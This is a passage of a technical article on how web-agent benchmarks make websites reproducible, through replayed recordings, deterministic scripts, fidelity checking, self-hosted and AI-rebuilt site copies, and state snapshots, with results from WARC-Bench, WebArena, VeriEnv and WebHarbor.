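
```
GET hotel.example/search?city=London&checkin=2026-12-12&nights=2&_t=1796470000456&sid=7c02
```

An exact comparison fails. A looser one finds that the method, site, path and three of the five parameters agree. The two that differ are `_t`, the time in milliseconds since the start of 1970, and `sid`, a session token. The new rule for this site drops both. If the system also puts the remaining parameters in alphabetical order, so that their order no longer matters, both requests have the signature

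```
GET hotel.example/search | checkin=2026-12-12 | city=London | nights=2
```

and the proxy returns the stored results. A search for three nights has a different signature and causes a miss, as it should, because the recording contains no results for three nights.

Now suppose the site fills in tomorrow's date by default. The `checkin` value would be 12 May in the recording and 6 December in the playback. A tester couldn't tell from that difference alone whether `checkin` can be ignored, like `_t`, or affects the results. If the rule dropped it, every search would return the hotels available on 12 May, whatever date the agent chose. Playing back the original session wouldn't expose the mistake, since that session needs only one set of results. The tester could catch it by changing one meaningful value at a time and confirming that each change causes a miss.

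### From one recorded route to a training set

Kar and colleagues took their tasks from InstaV3, which covers 146,000 websites. They kept a recorded session only if the agent completed its task under replay, which left 15,600 environments and their tasks. Each success shows that the recording contains at least one complete route to the goal, but gives little evidence about other routes.

A frozen site also doesn't provide a success check. Kar and colleagues had GPT-4o judge each run from its screenshots and actions, and its verdicts matched human ones 88% of the time. Besides "correct" and "incorrect", GPT-4o could answer "website failure" if, for example, a blank page or a server error had blocked an agent that was making reasonable progress. They excluded those runs from training, which is sensible because an agent shouldn't be penalized for a failure it didn't cause. In a benchmark, the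 same policy would exclude runs in which an agent took a reasonable but unrecorded route.

Agents trained on the recordings improved on live websites. The base model, with 8 billion parameters, completed 28.6% of tasks on Online-Mind2Web, 21.8% on WebTailBench and 24.1% on the shopping benchmark DeepShop. The version whose reinforcement learning used only recorded sites reached 35.3%, 30.2% and 35.8%. Training also included an initial stage of imitating successful runs, so the recordings probably don't account for the whole gain. A version trained on sites written by a language model did better on the first two benchmarks and 1.6 points worse on DeepShop, a gap about as large as the variation between repeated tests. These results suggest that replayed pages are realistic enough to teach skills that transfer to live sites, but they don't show whether an agent would score the same under replay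 as on the live site.

### WARC-Bench

*WARC-Bench* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2025) used replay for testing as well as training. The benchmark has 438 tasks, 238 for development and 200 for testing. Its environments come from 29 real websites, including GitHub, Zendesk and Google Earth, and 62 synthetic ones. All the test tasks use real sites. Each environment is a single WARC file with a starting address, and every run gets its own copy.

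A person needs between one and 20 actions to complete a task, such as selecting a date, moving a slider, filtering a list of support tickets or finding a number in a table. In slides for the 2026 ICLR conference, Srivastava and colleagues break the job of creating a GitHub repository into choosing the owner, typing a name and a description, making it private and setting the licence. These steps change only the form in the browser, which replay reproduces well, and none of them creates the repository.

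Programs can check such tasks because the results are visible in the page or the agent's reply. Some checks run a line of JavaScript in the finished page, for example to test whether a slider's value is 4. Others compare the page's address with the expected one. For questions, the check compares the agent's reply with a stored string or with structured data such as `{'total_tow_fee': 657}`. These reference answers stay correct because the page can't change. Srivastava and colleagues also word some tasks so that the result remains visible, for example by asking the agent to show only open tickets and leave the filter menu open.

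The table gives average success rates over three runs. The simple agent is one that Srivastava and colleagues wrote, which works from screenshots.

| Model and agent | 60 real development tasks | 200 test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, simple agent | 81.7% | 64.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, simple agent | 78.9% | 59.8% |
| GPT-5, simple agent | 61.7% | 51.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's own agent | 76.1% | 47.2% |
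| Qwen2.5-VL 72B, simple agent | 51.7% | 37.3% |

In the 2026 conference slides, Srivastava and colleagues still gave 64.8% as the highest score. That score came from a May 2025 model, so it is a poor guide to what current agents can do.

Three people completed an average of 87.1% of the 60 real development tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 81.7% of the same tasks. Comparing the human score with the 64.8% from the test set would be unfair, and would make the gap look about four times as large. Some people found the right answer but wrote it in slightly the wrong format, so the human score also partly reflects how answers were checked.

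Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.7 points higher on the test set with the simple agent than with Anthropic's. Both agents had the same recorded pages, so the difference must come from the agents themselves, including any tendency of one to request unrecorded content more often.

### Actions that the recording doesn't cover

A replay can return the response to every request that a person or an agent triggered during recording, but many other responses are missing. In WARC-Bench, a page with missing files produces an error unless the stored scripts can build the content. Sorting a table often works because a script rearranges rows already in the browser, but a new search usually fails because the results have to come from a server.

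The risk grows with the length of a task. Let *c* be the probability that the store can answer what the agent does at one step, and suppose for simplicity that the steps are independent. An agent completes *m* steps without a miss with probability

P(no miss) = cᵐ

If *c* is 0.95, the figure is 95% for one step, about 60% for ten steps and 36% for twenty. This is one reason replay suits WARC-Bench's short tasks better than a full booking. The value of *c* also varies between agents. An agent that resembles the recording agent will tend to follow the same route, while a better agent that takes a shortcut may run into an error. Recording several people and agents on each task would reduce the advantage of resembling the recording agent.

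*WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) cites this limited coverage of interactions and instead rebuilds working sites from captured material. When its verification program finds a fault in a rebuilt site, the system can repair the fault or return to the original site for the missing part.

### Writes and protected sites

A write is a request that changes data on the server, such as a booking or a message. During replay there is no server to change. If the recording for the London task stopped before the final click, the agent gets an error when it tries to book. To record a confirmation page, the tester has to book a flat for real and then cancel it. A loose matching rule may then return that page, which says "12 to 14 December", to an agent that chose 13 to 15 December, and a check that looks for a confirmation page would pass the run. Even after a correct booking, the user's list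 of trips would still show what it showed in the recording.

Kar and colleagues say that tasks requiring the site to store changes are hard to obtain from recordings alone, which is partly why they generated synthetic sites. *MintAct* (2026), a paper on a later visual agent, lists Weblica-Cache among its environments but takes its 10,000 web tasks for reinforcement learning from the synthetic sites.

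Replay also requires a successful visit to the real site, though it protects later runs from bot checks. Srivastava and colleagues note that testers often can't archive sites that block robots or use the protection service Cloudflare, and chose their 29 real sites partly because recording worked on them. A recording of a logged-in account may also contain session cookies and personal details that the tester can't safely publish.

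### The tasks that survive

Keeping only the tasks that an agent solved under replay removes broken recordings, but it also removes working tasks that were too difficult for that agent. Suppose 1,000 recorded tasks can all be completed, and half are easy and half hard. The recording agent solves 80% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones. The filter keeps 400 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, so the easy share rises from 50% to 80%. A new agent that completes 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones would score 65% on the original set and 80% on the filtered one.

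The numbers are illustrative, and Kar and colleagues didn't use Weblica-Cache as a benchmark. They tested their agents on live websites and on synthetic sites kept out of training. The filter clearly helps with training, since an agent learns little from a task that nobody can complete. A benchmark builder could instead have a person attempt each task the agent failed under replay, and discard only those the recording makes impossible.

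## Making page scripts behave the same on replay

A replay can return exactly the recorded responses and still produce a different page, because the page's scripts run again each time. A script may read the clock, draw a random number, time an operation or look up the screen size, and none of those values comes from the server.

The order in which scripts finish also varies. Suppose one script builds a menu and another makes its items respond to clicks. If the second finishes first, it finds no items, and clicking the menu does nothing. The page may have worked during recording only because the second script came from a slower server. On replay both arrive almost at once, so the second can finish first.

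*Jawa* (Goel, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), which describes a system for archiving web pages, lists the factors that can change what a script does. Data on the server and data saved in the browser stop varying once a page is archived, because the archive always returns the same copy and each visit starts with an empty browser. The same is true of a benchmark that gives every run a fresh browser. Device characteristics, the date, random numbers, timing and the order of execution can still differ.

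### An advertisement frame with a new address each time

In *Archiving and Replaying Current Web Advertisements*, Reid, Poole and colleagues (2025) collected 279 advertisements from 17 web pages. They saved every file needed for 273 of them, yet 55 failed to appear when they replayed the pages.

Random numbers caused some of these failures. Google places certain advertisements in a SafeFrame, a page within the page that limits what the advertisement can do to its surroundings. A Google script puts a fresh random value in the frame's address. In simplified form, the two requests might look like this:

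```
Recording:  https://a81f03.frames.example/container.html
Replay:     https://5c92e7.frames.example/container.html
```

The recording contains the frame, but only under the first address. The second request is a cache miss, so the browser never loads the frame or anything the frame would have requested.

Reid and colleagues trace the mismatch to the replay software, which overwrites the seed, the number from which a random number generator computes its sequence. A fixed seed makes replays match one another, but they can all still differ from the recording. To reproduce the recorded address, a tester also has to control the random numbers during recording.

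An empty advertisement slot rarely affects a task, but if a request for a shop's search results contains a changing timestamp, the agent may see no products.

### Replacing the clock and the random numbers

Google built Web Page Replay to measure how fast browsers load pages. *Parallel Performance-Energy Predictive Modeling of Browsers* (Zambre, Bergstrom et al., 2020) describes how the tool directs the browser's requests to a local server, which returns a 404 error for anything missing from the recording. The tool also adds a short script called `deterministic.js` to each page. Such a script must run before the site's own code, so mod_pagespeed's *Page Speed Optimization Libraries 1.13.35.1* inserts one at the start of the page's head.

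The script replaces two functions that page code calls often, `Math.random` and `Date`. In the version from Google (2012), the first 25 calls to `Math.random` return 0.462, the next 25 return 0.562, and so on. The value wraps around from 0.962 to 0.062, so there are only ten possible values. The clock starts on 29 February 2008 and moves forward 50 milliseconds after every 25 readings, regardless of how much real time has passed.

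This gives the same address in recording and replay only if scripts call `Math.random` in nearly the same order. Each value repeats 25 times, so most small changes in order don't affect the address. But suppose the advertisement script makes the 25th call during recording, and on replay another script finishes early, so the advertisement script makes the 26th call instead. It then receives 0.562 instead of 0.462, and the frame's address changes again.

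The 2012 script also leaves some sources of variation unchanged, including `performance.now`, which scripts use for precise timing, and `crypto.getRandomValues`, a second source of random numbers. A version from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, does replace `crypto.getRandomValues`.

### How fixed values break a page

Some code needs values that change. With the 2012 script, a loop that draws random numbers until one exceeds 0.97 never ends. A page that labels new list items with random identifiers may give 25 items the same identifier, so clicking "delete" on one item removes another.

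The slow clock can also delay timed changes to a page. Suppose a button becomes active after ten seconds, and the page checks the time once a second. If nothing else reads the clock, it needs 5,000 readings to advance ten seconds, in 200 steps of 50 milliseconds. The button then becomes active after about 83 minutes, which is too late for any agent to use it.

These cases are invented, but *Addressing the Adverse Impacts of JavaScript on Web Archives*, conference slides by Goel, Zhu and colleagues (2023), shows a real page that broke once every source of variation was held constant. Adding the script can itself cause a failure. Mozilla's developers use a similar script in Firefox's speed tests, and Bebe reports in *Recording bbc.com with mozproxy and inject deterministic js failure* that a BBC news page hung during recording with the script and loaded normally without it. Bebe suspected that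 the cause was the recording tool's changes to the page's Content Security Policy, a header that lists the scripts a page may run.

A benchmark can avoid most of this by setting the page's clock to the recording time at the start of each run and letting it run at normal speed. Timers then work, "tomorrow" means the same day in every run, and a date picker doesn't open in 2008 on a page that offers rooms for 2026. Times still differ by fractions of a second between runs, so the replay needs tolerant matching for URLs that contain a precise time.

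### Which differences cause missing files

Goel and colleagues tested whether an archive needs to control every source of variation. They loaded each of 3,000 archived pages from 300 sites three times, first on a desktop computer, then on a simulated iPhone 6, then on the same desktop again.

| Comparison with the first desktop load | What differed | Pages that requested at least one new address |
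|---|---|---|
| Simulated iPhone 6 | Device, date, random numbers, timing | 72% |
| Same desktop again | Date, random numbers, timing | 52% |

They then tried two ways of matching each new address to a recorded one. The simpler method ignores the query string, the part after the question mark. The other picks the recorded address that needs the fewest single-character changes to become the new one (the smallest Levenshtein distance). For example, `?rnd=4734` becomes `?rnd=7765` in three changes. Ignoring the query string works for Amazon's advertisement frame, which has its random value there, but Google's frame has its random value in the subdomain and needs the second method.

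Either method found nearly all the missing files when only the date, random numbers and timing differed, but when the device differed, many requests had no counterpart in the recording. For example, the *New York Times* site loads a video player script on phones but not on desktops, so a desktop recording doesn't contain it.

Goel and colleagues therefore left the clock and random numbers alone and relied on matching. They did fix the device characteristics, so every visitor's browser reports the recorded values. They included even values that don't affect any address, because a page that gets phone values from one function and desktop values from another may run code that it never set up.

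Matching can only help if the clock and random numbers change the addresses a page requests without changing which code runs. To check whether this holds, the researchers analysed 300 pages with a tool that explores every path a script could take, which took about 20 minutes per page. The date, random numbers and timing values did not affect the path on any of these pages. The researchers acknowledge exceptions, such as a countdown that changes colour near its deadline.

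For its main evaluation, the Jawa paper recorded 3,000 pages from the live web on a desktop and loaded them as an iPhone 6. With the Internet Archive's techniques, 7% of requests failed on the median page and 36% on the page at the 95th percentile. With Jawa, both figures fell to zero. The paper reports that more than 99% of pages had no failed requests, while the 2023 slides give 95%.

The gain is likely to be smaller in an agent benchmark. Opening desktop recordings on a phone is a hard test, and recording and replaying with the same browser avoids most of the device problem. Ignoring query strings is also riskier with agents. Goel and colleagues assume that query strings rarely affect the content of a response, which is reasonable for the files that make up an archived page but not for a hotel search.

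The device can still vary by accident when different agents share a recording. Srivastava and colleagues used screenshots of 1280 by 720 pixels for the models they trained on WARC-Bench. If another team's agent uses a much narrower window, some sites will switch to their mobile layout and request files missing from the recording. The browser version also matters because Chromium has refused to load insecure scripts on secure pages since 2015, so a page recorded before then may lose scripts in a current browser.

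Advertisers and other outside companies supply many of the scripts that vary, but removing all third-party scripts can break many of a page's controls. Goel and colleagues tried this on 150 pages with 224 working menus, tabs, image carousels and similar controls, and only 42% of the controls still worked. When they removed only scripts on a list they had compiled by hand, all 224 worked. All 224 had also worked with the Internet Archive's techniques, so Jawa improved file loading but not the number of these controls that worked.

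### Recording every input to the browser

*Interactive Record/Replay for Web Application Debugging*, by Burg, Bailey and colleagues, describes Timelapse, a 2013 debugging tool that makes scripts run in the same order on replay, which neither a replacement clock nor tolerant matching does. Timelapse's recording system, Dolos, runs inside the WebKit browser engine. It saves the inputs that start code running, such as keystrokes, mouse movements, timers and network responses, and the values that running code reads, including the time, random numbers and cookies.

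For each input, Dolos records how many events the page had processed when the input arrived. On replay, it supplies each input at the same point in that count, so the page's JavaScript does the same things in the same order even if the computer is slower. Recording slowed interactive pages by less than 10% and other test programs by up to 65%. Dolos also compares measures such as the number of page elements between the recording and the replay, and warns the developer if they differ.

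Agents cannot be tested inside such a replay, because it reproduces a single run. Dolos blocks real mouse and keyboard input, since a new click would make the page diverge from the run whose inputs were recorded. The method could still help testers examine a disputed run. They could pause the replay just before a click that had no effect and inspect the page's variables, which screenshots don't show.

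### What scripts do when they run again

Hantke, Snyder and colleagues (*Web Execution Bundles*, 2025) measured how differently scripts behave when replayed from a HAR or WARC recording. They visited sites from a list of the 10,000 most popular and saved each visit simultaneously as HAR, WARC and their own `.web` format, which also logs what the scripts did. They then replayed the HAR files with mitmproxy and the WARC files with pywb, a widely used program for serving archived pages.

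Researchers counted how often scripts on each of 8,150 sites called certain browser functions that control styling or pass messages between parts of a page. This gave 42,179 counts from the original visits to compare with the replays.

| | `.web` log | HAR replay | WARC replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts equal to those of the original visit | 93% | 54% | 54% |
| Average difference from the original visit | 0.7% | 13.9% | 13.3% |

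Most of the mismatches on replay were missing calls. In one example, a Google ad slot showed only a static logo on replay, while on the live site an ad loaded after a few seconds and called many styling functions. Sites that use Cloudflare's bot protection also tended to make fewer calls, probably because their scripts could no longer exchange messages with Cloudflare's servers.

The 46% of replayed pages with mismatched counts were not necessarily broken. One extra call in 1,000 is enough to cause a mismatch, and many of the missing calls came from advertisements that no task needs. A second test is closer to what an agent might click. Hantke and colleagues looked for sites where scripts had added elements with inline event handlers, which are code written into an element to run when, for example, a user clicks it. They found 1,644 such sites in the original visits, 1,472 in the WARC replays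 (10% fewer) and 1,368 in the HAR replays (17% fewer). Some of those handlers also belong to advertisements.

The `.web` log matches the original visit because it never runs the scripts again. Like a Dolos recording, it can show what happened during a visit but can't respond to a new click.

### Finding pages that replay wrongly

Replay fidelity is how closely a replayed page looks and behaves like the page that was recorded. Zhu, Sun and Madhyastha (2026), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Errors in Serving Archived Web Pages*, found that testing it by comparing screenshots mostly produces false alarms. Screenshots differed on 69% of 80,000 archived pages served with pywb, but when they inspected a sample of those differing pages by hand, about 70% had nothing wrong with them. Many contained a video, an animation or a carousel that the two screenshots had captured at different moments.

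FidEx compares what scripts do to a page when an archive saves it with what they do when the archive later serves the copy. In both loads, it records every change a script makes to a visible element, along with the chain of function calls that led to it. An element passes if its layout is the same in both loads or if the same script changes produced it. For example, a carousel that shows its second picture in one load and its fourth in the other passes, because the same code put both pictures there. FidEx repeats the comparison after triggering the page's menus, buttons and other controls.

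FidEx flagged 15% of the pages, and only 8–9% of a sample of these were false alarms. However, two checkers agreed that four of 100 pages it had passed were faulty. If that small sample is typical, the true share of faulty pages is closer to 17%.

FidEx had to wait long enough before comparing pages. When it captured the page as soon as network traffic stopped, as some archiving tools do, its false alarms rose to 26–27%. Some pages took up to a minute to begin moving. An agent framework that waits only for network traffic to stop may also take its screenshot too early.

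Most of these faults came from the way public archives serve pages. An archive can't expect every visitor to set up a proxy and trust its certificate, so it rewrites each page, including its scripts, to make the browser fetch files from the archive. This sometimes breaks the scripts. Zhu and colleagues worked with pywb's developers to fix the four most common errors, which reduced the share of flagged pages from 15% to 9%.

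A benchmark that replays traffic through a proxy doesn't need to rewrite anything, so neither figure applies to it directly. Zhu and colleagues' page selection provides a more relevant one. They loaded 100,000 pages three times each through pywb's proxy mode, which leaves scripts unchanged. About 83,000 matched the original every time, both on loading and after up to 20 kinds of interaction, and only these were kept. So roughly 17% failed at least once without any rewriting. Possible reasons include incomplete recordings, variation in the scripts and features that pywb doesn't support. Some of these failures must be false alarms, since FidEx made these comparisons too.

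### When a dead menu counts against the agent

About two-thirds of the pages FidEx flagged had visible problems, such as missing pictures. The rest had features that did not work. On an archived page from Virginia Commonwealth University, pointing at the menu bar no longer opened the menu. On a copy of Google's home page, clicking the icon for Google's other services failed to load the list of services, and the browser reported no script error.

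Suppose a task asks for a fact that an agent can find only through such a menu. The agent moves the pointer to the right place, receives an unchanged screenshot, tries again and runs out of steps. The success check records a failure, and the trajectory looks as if the agent had missed the menu by a few pixels. A model judge that discounts runs blocked by blank pages or server errors, as Kar and colleagues' did, would probably still count this as the agent's failure, because the rest of the page looks normal.

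A menu that doesn't work on replay can change which agent ranks higher, just as a gap in the recording can. An agent that uses the site's search box may never need the menu, while an equally capable agent that browses through the menu gets stuck.

Browser error messages are a poor way to find these faults. About 30% of the faulty rewrites that FidEx identified caused no additional error message, and only 44% of the additional errors on faulty pages contributed to the fault. A better test is to run a fixed program that operates each control a task depends on, once during recording and again during replay. If a menu opens during recording but not during replay, the environment is at fault, and the tester can repair or remove the task before scoring any agent. FidEx took a median of about 20 seconds to check a page, so one machine could check 1,000 pages in roughly six hours.

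## Self-hosted sites and rebuilt copies of real ones

Self-hosting means running the whole site, including its database, so that an agent can make a booking. This isn't possible with a recording, because replay has no server to update. When the agent in the London task confirms its stay, the site saves the booking, marks those nights as taken and lists the stay among the user's trips. If the agent searches for three nights instead of two, it gets the right results rather than a cache miss, because the server generates each page on request.

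The tester then needs the software for every site, and companies such as Airbnb and Amazon don't publish theirs. Benchmark builders have installed similar open-source software, written their own imitations of well-known sites, or had coding agents (language models that write and run programs) produce sites in bulk.

### Open-source software with imported data

Zhou and colleagues chose the sites for WebArena by sorting about 200 examples from their own browser histories into categories. They set up one site for each of the four most prominent categories, then added a map, an encyclopedia and some smaller tools.

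| Site | Software | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | Magento | About 90,000 products in more than 300 categories |
| Forum | Postmill, which resembles Reddit | 95 forums, 127,390 posts, 661,781 users |
| Code hosting | GitLab | 300 projects, more than 1,000 contributors |
| Shop administration | Magento's pages for shop owners | Magento's sample data |
| Map | OpenStreetMap | Northeastern United States |
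| Encyclopedia | Kiwix, an offline reader | English Wikipedia as of May 2023 |

Real businesses use GitLab and Magento, so both have many working features that no task requires, and an agent can try an approach that the task writers never considered. The accounts also have histories. The shopper has placed more than 35 orders over two years, so a task can require the agent to find when they last bought shampoo.

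Zhou and colleagues package each site as a Docker image, which contains the program, its database and the other software it needs. They cut the map to one region because of storage limits, and picked forums about cities in that region so that a task could combine a forum post with a route on the map.

This approach needs good open-source software for each kind of site, which probably helps explain why WebArena has so few sites. It also takes a lot of computing resources. *Evolving GUI Web Agent Environments*, the web page of the later WebHarbor project, describes WebArena as rich in content but too heavy for training that needs thousands of runs.

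### New versions of well-known sites

For REAL, Garg and colleagues wrote 11 sites that imitate specific services, including Omnizon (Amazon), UDriver (Uber) and FlyUnified (United Airlines). They used React and Next.js, common tools for building modern websites, so that scripts would build much of each page in the browser and agents couldn't rely on simple HTML.

The sites' data (some of it AI-generated) and dates never change, and events that would be unpredictable on the real service become settings. On Uber, for example, the fare depends on demand and the app may fail to find a driver. On UDriver, the tester chooses the fare multiplier, the length of the wait and whether the search for a driver fails. The tester does this by opening an address such as

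```
/config?error_finding_driver=true
```

at the start of the run. Every agent with that setting meets the same failure, which a tester could never arrange on Uber.

Another setting simulates network delay, with a default of 2,000 milliseconds. A fixed delay doesn't guarantee identical screenshots, because the time an agent takes to act can vary. An agent that looks after one second may see a loading page, while one that looks after three seconds sees the result. The test program therefore has to wait until the page stops changing.

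REAL's sites keep their state in browser storage, so the tester doesn't have to run a database, but nobody outside the agent's browser shares that state. A message to the landlord of the London flat reaches nobody, and no other guest can book the flat during the run unless a script simulates it. REAL also lets agents run their own JavaScript in the page, so an agent could in principle write a booking into storage without using the site's interface.

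Garg and colleagues host the sites publicly, so other researchers don't have to install anything but do depend on the team to keep the sites online and unchanged. This is a milder version of the problem with live websites.

### Sites that coding agents write in bulk

Kar and colleagues, who recorded real sites for Weblica-Cache, also generated a set of invented sites called Weblica-Synth. GPT-5.2 examined screenshots from attempts at Online-Mind2Web tasks and listed 19,721 skills that the tasks require, such as opening a dropdown menu. The researchers combined these skills into 144 groups. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then wrote 310 sites for the groups and 2,500 for the most frequent individual skills.

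Each site also had a randomly chosen subject, from aviation to zoology, and one of 961 visual styles. Without these random choices, the sites looked much alike. In one task, the agent opens a motocross rider's profile, changes the rider's number from 42 to 77, enters a new team name and saves the changes.

The sites are static files with no server behind them, and scripts save values such as the contents of a basket in browser storage. Partly because of this design and partly because the researchers skip animations, each action takes 50 to 150 milliseconds, compared with about 1.5 seconds before. The sites may be easier than real ones, though. Before extra training, the 8-billion-parameter model completed 56.9% of tasks on held-out Weblica-Synth sites and 28.6% on Online-Mind2Web. The tasks and judges also differ, so realism may explain only part of that gap.

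VeriEnv, introduced by Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, uses a coding agent to copy real websites. The agent, GPT-5.2, works from screenshots of a site and writes the pages, a server, a database and Python functions that query the site's data. It then uses the new site in a browser and fixes the faults it finds. The average site took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60, including debugging and task writing. The agent has to infer most of what happens after a click, because screenshots show only what a site looks like.

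The process failed for 39 of 136 websites. The most common problems were basic, such as a missing script to start the server. Some sites also clashed because more than 100 shared one machine, which separate Docker containers would prevent. Chae and colleagues trained their agents on 97 sites, the number left after those failures. If the average cost covers failed attempts too, each working site cost about $5.

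Four graduate students then tested a small sample of the copies. They rated the appearance 4.7 out of 5, but the functions were less reliable:

| Function | Share of tests in which it worked |
|---|---|
| Navigation | 100% |
| Forms | 100% |
| Login | 95% |
| Signup | 94% |
| Filters | 88% |
| Search | 81% |

A single task may need several of these features. If faults were independent, signup, login, search and filters would all work on about 64% of sites (0.94 × 0.95 × 0.81 × 0.88). Faults probably cluster on the worst sites, so the true share is likely between 64% and 81%.

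Sites that deliver documents or video are especially hard to copy. Chae and colleagues suggest using dummy PDF files and sample videos for services such as arXiv and YouTube. An agent could still practise finding and downloading a paper, but it could not answer questions about what the paper found.

### WebHarbor

WebHarbor adds extensive human review to this process. Its first release contains copies of the 15 websites used in WebVoyager, including Amazon, Booking, ESPN and Google Search. One command starts all 15 from a single Docker image. Each site has its own port on the tester's computer, from 40000 to 40014, so the agent visits `localhost:40001` instead of Amazon.

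WebHarbor's *Contributor Guide* explains how to build a site. A coding agent maps the live site's pages, downloads real images and text, and writes a server with a database in SQLite, which stores everything in one file. The database holds 50 to 200 records of each main type, such as products or hotels, and four test users with existing baskets and orders. The images and databases, about 2.8 GB at that stage, are stored online separately from the code. A file in the code specifies the exact version to download, which prevents testers from combining new code with old data.

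Copying all of Amazon would be impractical, so the tasks determine what each site contains. The coding agent tries every task and adds whatever page, form or record is missing. This can make tasks too easy. If the task is to find a certain phone and the database contains only that phone, the agent being tested doesn't need to search. WebHarbor therefore asks contributors to provide at least six results for a search, with no more than half of them meeting every condition. Contributors also have to move decisive details off the results page, so the agent must open an item to read them.

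Coding agents often missed such problems. The November 2026 paper *WebHarbor* reports a pilot study of 26 sites, of which 13 had visual defects, such as pictures that didn't match their descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow interactions, such as buttons that did nothing. Human reviewers now compare each copy with the original and carry out every task. A site goes through two or three rounds of review, each lasting one or two hours.

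By November, 57 contributors had built 153 sites with 3,518 tasks in about five months. The reviews would have taken roughly 300 to 900 hours, on top of about a day to build each site. VeriEnv needs far less human work, but the two projects measured quality differently, so it's unclear how much the extra effort improves the sites.

*WebHarbor* covers many tasks that live benchmarks avoid, including 1,117 that require the agent to log in and 1,253 that make a lasting change to the site's data. *WebHarbor* also reports that bot detection blocked about 38% of Online-Mind2Web tasks on the live web.

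### A separate world for each task

The copies described so far give every task on a site much the same starting data. WebStep, the set of ten sites and 1,800 tasks from June 2026, generates new data for each task. Chung and colleagues build this data, which they call a world, in three steps:

1. The generator creates the item the agent has to find, with attributes that meet every condition in the instruction.
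2. It adds a chosen number of "hard negatives", which look right in a list but fail a condition that is visible only on the item's own page.
3. It fills the remaining places with random items that are clearly different from the target.

In the London task, a hard negative could be a flat with the right price and rating whose full listing rules out the dates the user wants. With one hard negative, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item in 98.7% of tasks; with three, it did so in 89.8%. The share for UI-TARS, a much smaller model, fell from 53.8% to 37.3%. Testers can't adjust a live site's difficulty this way.

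One whole number, the seed, fixes all the random choices in a world. A toy generator shows how. Start with a seed x₀ and compute each new number from the previous one:

xₙ₊₁ = (5xₙ + 3) mod 16

"Mod 16" means the remainder after division by 16. With a seed of 7, the next four numbers are always 6, 1, 8 and 11. If the nightly prices of four flats are set at £100 plus ten times each of these numbers in turn, the flats cost £160, £110, £180 and £210, and the second is the cheapest.

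The seed reproduces the same prices only if the program stays the same. Suppose a developer adds a line that draws one random number for a banner before the program sets the prices. With the seed still at 7, the flats now receive 1, 8, 11 and 10, and their prices become £110, £180, £210 and £200. The stored answer is now wrong because the first flat has become the cheapest.

Some database resets in VeriEnv didn't preserve the random seeds used to fill the site, so the data changed while the stored answers stayed the same. Chae and colleagues found that this was the most common cause of wrong verdicts in their human evaluation. They could fix these errors by recomputing the answers from the current data. WebHarbor avoids the problem by saving the finished database and copying it back instead of generating the data again.

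To build the WebStep sites, Chung and colleagues recorded typical activities on real websites. Claude Opus 4.6 then turned the recordings into a formal description of each site's states and actions, and then into a working site. People reviewed every stage. The researchers also generated a correct solution for each task and ran it in a browser, which confirmed that the task was possible.

### Feeds, rankings, advertisements and the clock

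None of these environments needs a live advertising exchange. Removing the ad auctions eliminates one of the largest sources of variation between page loads, along with the pop-ups and late-loading banners that agents encounter on real pages. A builder can still include an ad as a fixed part of the page. The environments differ more in how they order content and handle dates.

| Environment | Feeds and search results | Dates and time |
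|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Ordinary shop, forum and code-hosting software sorts a fixed import | The content stops at the import date, but the software can still read the clock |
| REAL | Fixed data | Locked dates and time zones |
| Weblica-Synth | Static content, searched by scripts written for each site | Depends on each site's scripts |
| VeriEnv | Generated search code, with data filled from random seeds | Depends on each site's code |
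| WebStep | Fixed rules for search and sorting, with data from the task's seed | Part of the generated world |
| WebHarbor | Ranked by the number of matching words | Depends on each site's code |

WebArena's imported orders and posts have fixed dates, but a Docker container normally uses the clock of the computer it runs on, so a sales report for "the last 30 days" would eventually be empty. Testers can avoid this by naming exact dates in the task or by setting the container's clock back.

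WebHarbor's search method is easy to state. For a query *q* and a record *d*, the score is the number of words they share:

score(q, d) = |words(q) ∩ words(d)|

The site shows every record with a score above zero. WebHarbor gives "Boston Celtic players" as an example of a query that would fail if every word had to match. Under the scoring rule, a record titled "Boston Celtics roster" appears in the results because it matches on "Boston". Every visitor gets the same ranking, and a tester can work out why one item ranked above another.

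This is much simpler than real search. On Amazon, the order of results may also depend on sales, payments from advertisers and the shopper's history. The difference matters most for WebHarbor's copy of Google Search. When a site holds a few hundred records and returns any record that shares a word with the query, even a poorly worded query may find the target, so the copy is a weak test of how well an agent searches the web.

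### What the copies leave out

Chung and colleagues acknowledge that their sites lack personalized recommendations, live updates, content that loads late and third-party services. Their random data also misses patterns found in real data. On real sites, a few products attract most of the reviews, and city-centre flats tend to cost more. An agent that uses such patterns gains nothing from them on a site that assigns prices at random.

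Missing features can also create shortcuts. Garg and colleagues cite evidence that agents can exploit shortcuts in WebArena that real sites don't offer. A replica with only ten pages has a similar weakness because an agent could open every page instead of searching. A high score on a small copy therefore doesn't show that the agent could find the same item among millions.

When Amazon redesigns its checkout, a copy of the site keeps the old one. This keeps scores from different years comparable, but the benchmark tests an increasingly outdated version of the web. A builder can update the copy, as WebHarbor's contributors do when they add harder tasks, but then has to number the versions and stop comparing scores across them.

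Self-hosting still depends on outside sources, because testers have to download the files from somewhere. If the file containing WebArena's copy of Wikipedia became unavailable, for example, new testers couldn't run the tasks that need it. Even a small loss can matter in a close comparison. If 20 of 800 tasks can't run, an agent that passes 546 of the other 780 scores 70.0%, but its score on all 800 could be anywhere from 68.3% to 70.8%. Keeping copies of the files in several places, with a checksum (a short code computed from a file's contents) to confirm that the copies are identical, would make such losses less likely.

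## Saving, restoring and isolating the state of an environment

An agent that books a flat on a self-hosted site leaves a booking in the site's database, and the next agent has to start without it. Testers therefore save a snapshot, a copy of the environment's state, and reset the environment to it before each run. This works only if the snapshot includes everything that affects the site's later responses, some of which is usually stored outside the database.

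### What a snapshot has to include

Suppose a copy of a booking site keeps a search index, a separate file that lists which flats are free on which dates, to speed up searches. In the London task, an agent books the flat for 12 to 14 December. The site records the booking in its database and removes the flat from the index for those dates. The tester then restores the database but forgets to restore the index. An agent that searches for the flat doesn't find it and reports that it is unavailable. An agent that opens the flat from the list of past trips, which comes from the database, can book it. The second agent looks better only because it avoided a fault in the reset.

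Other omissions cause different errors:

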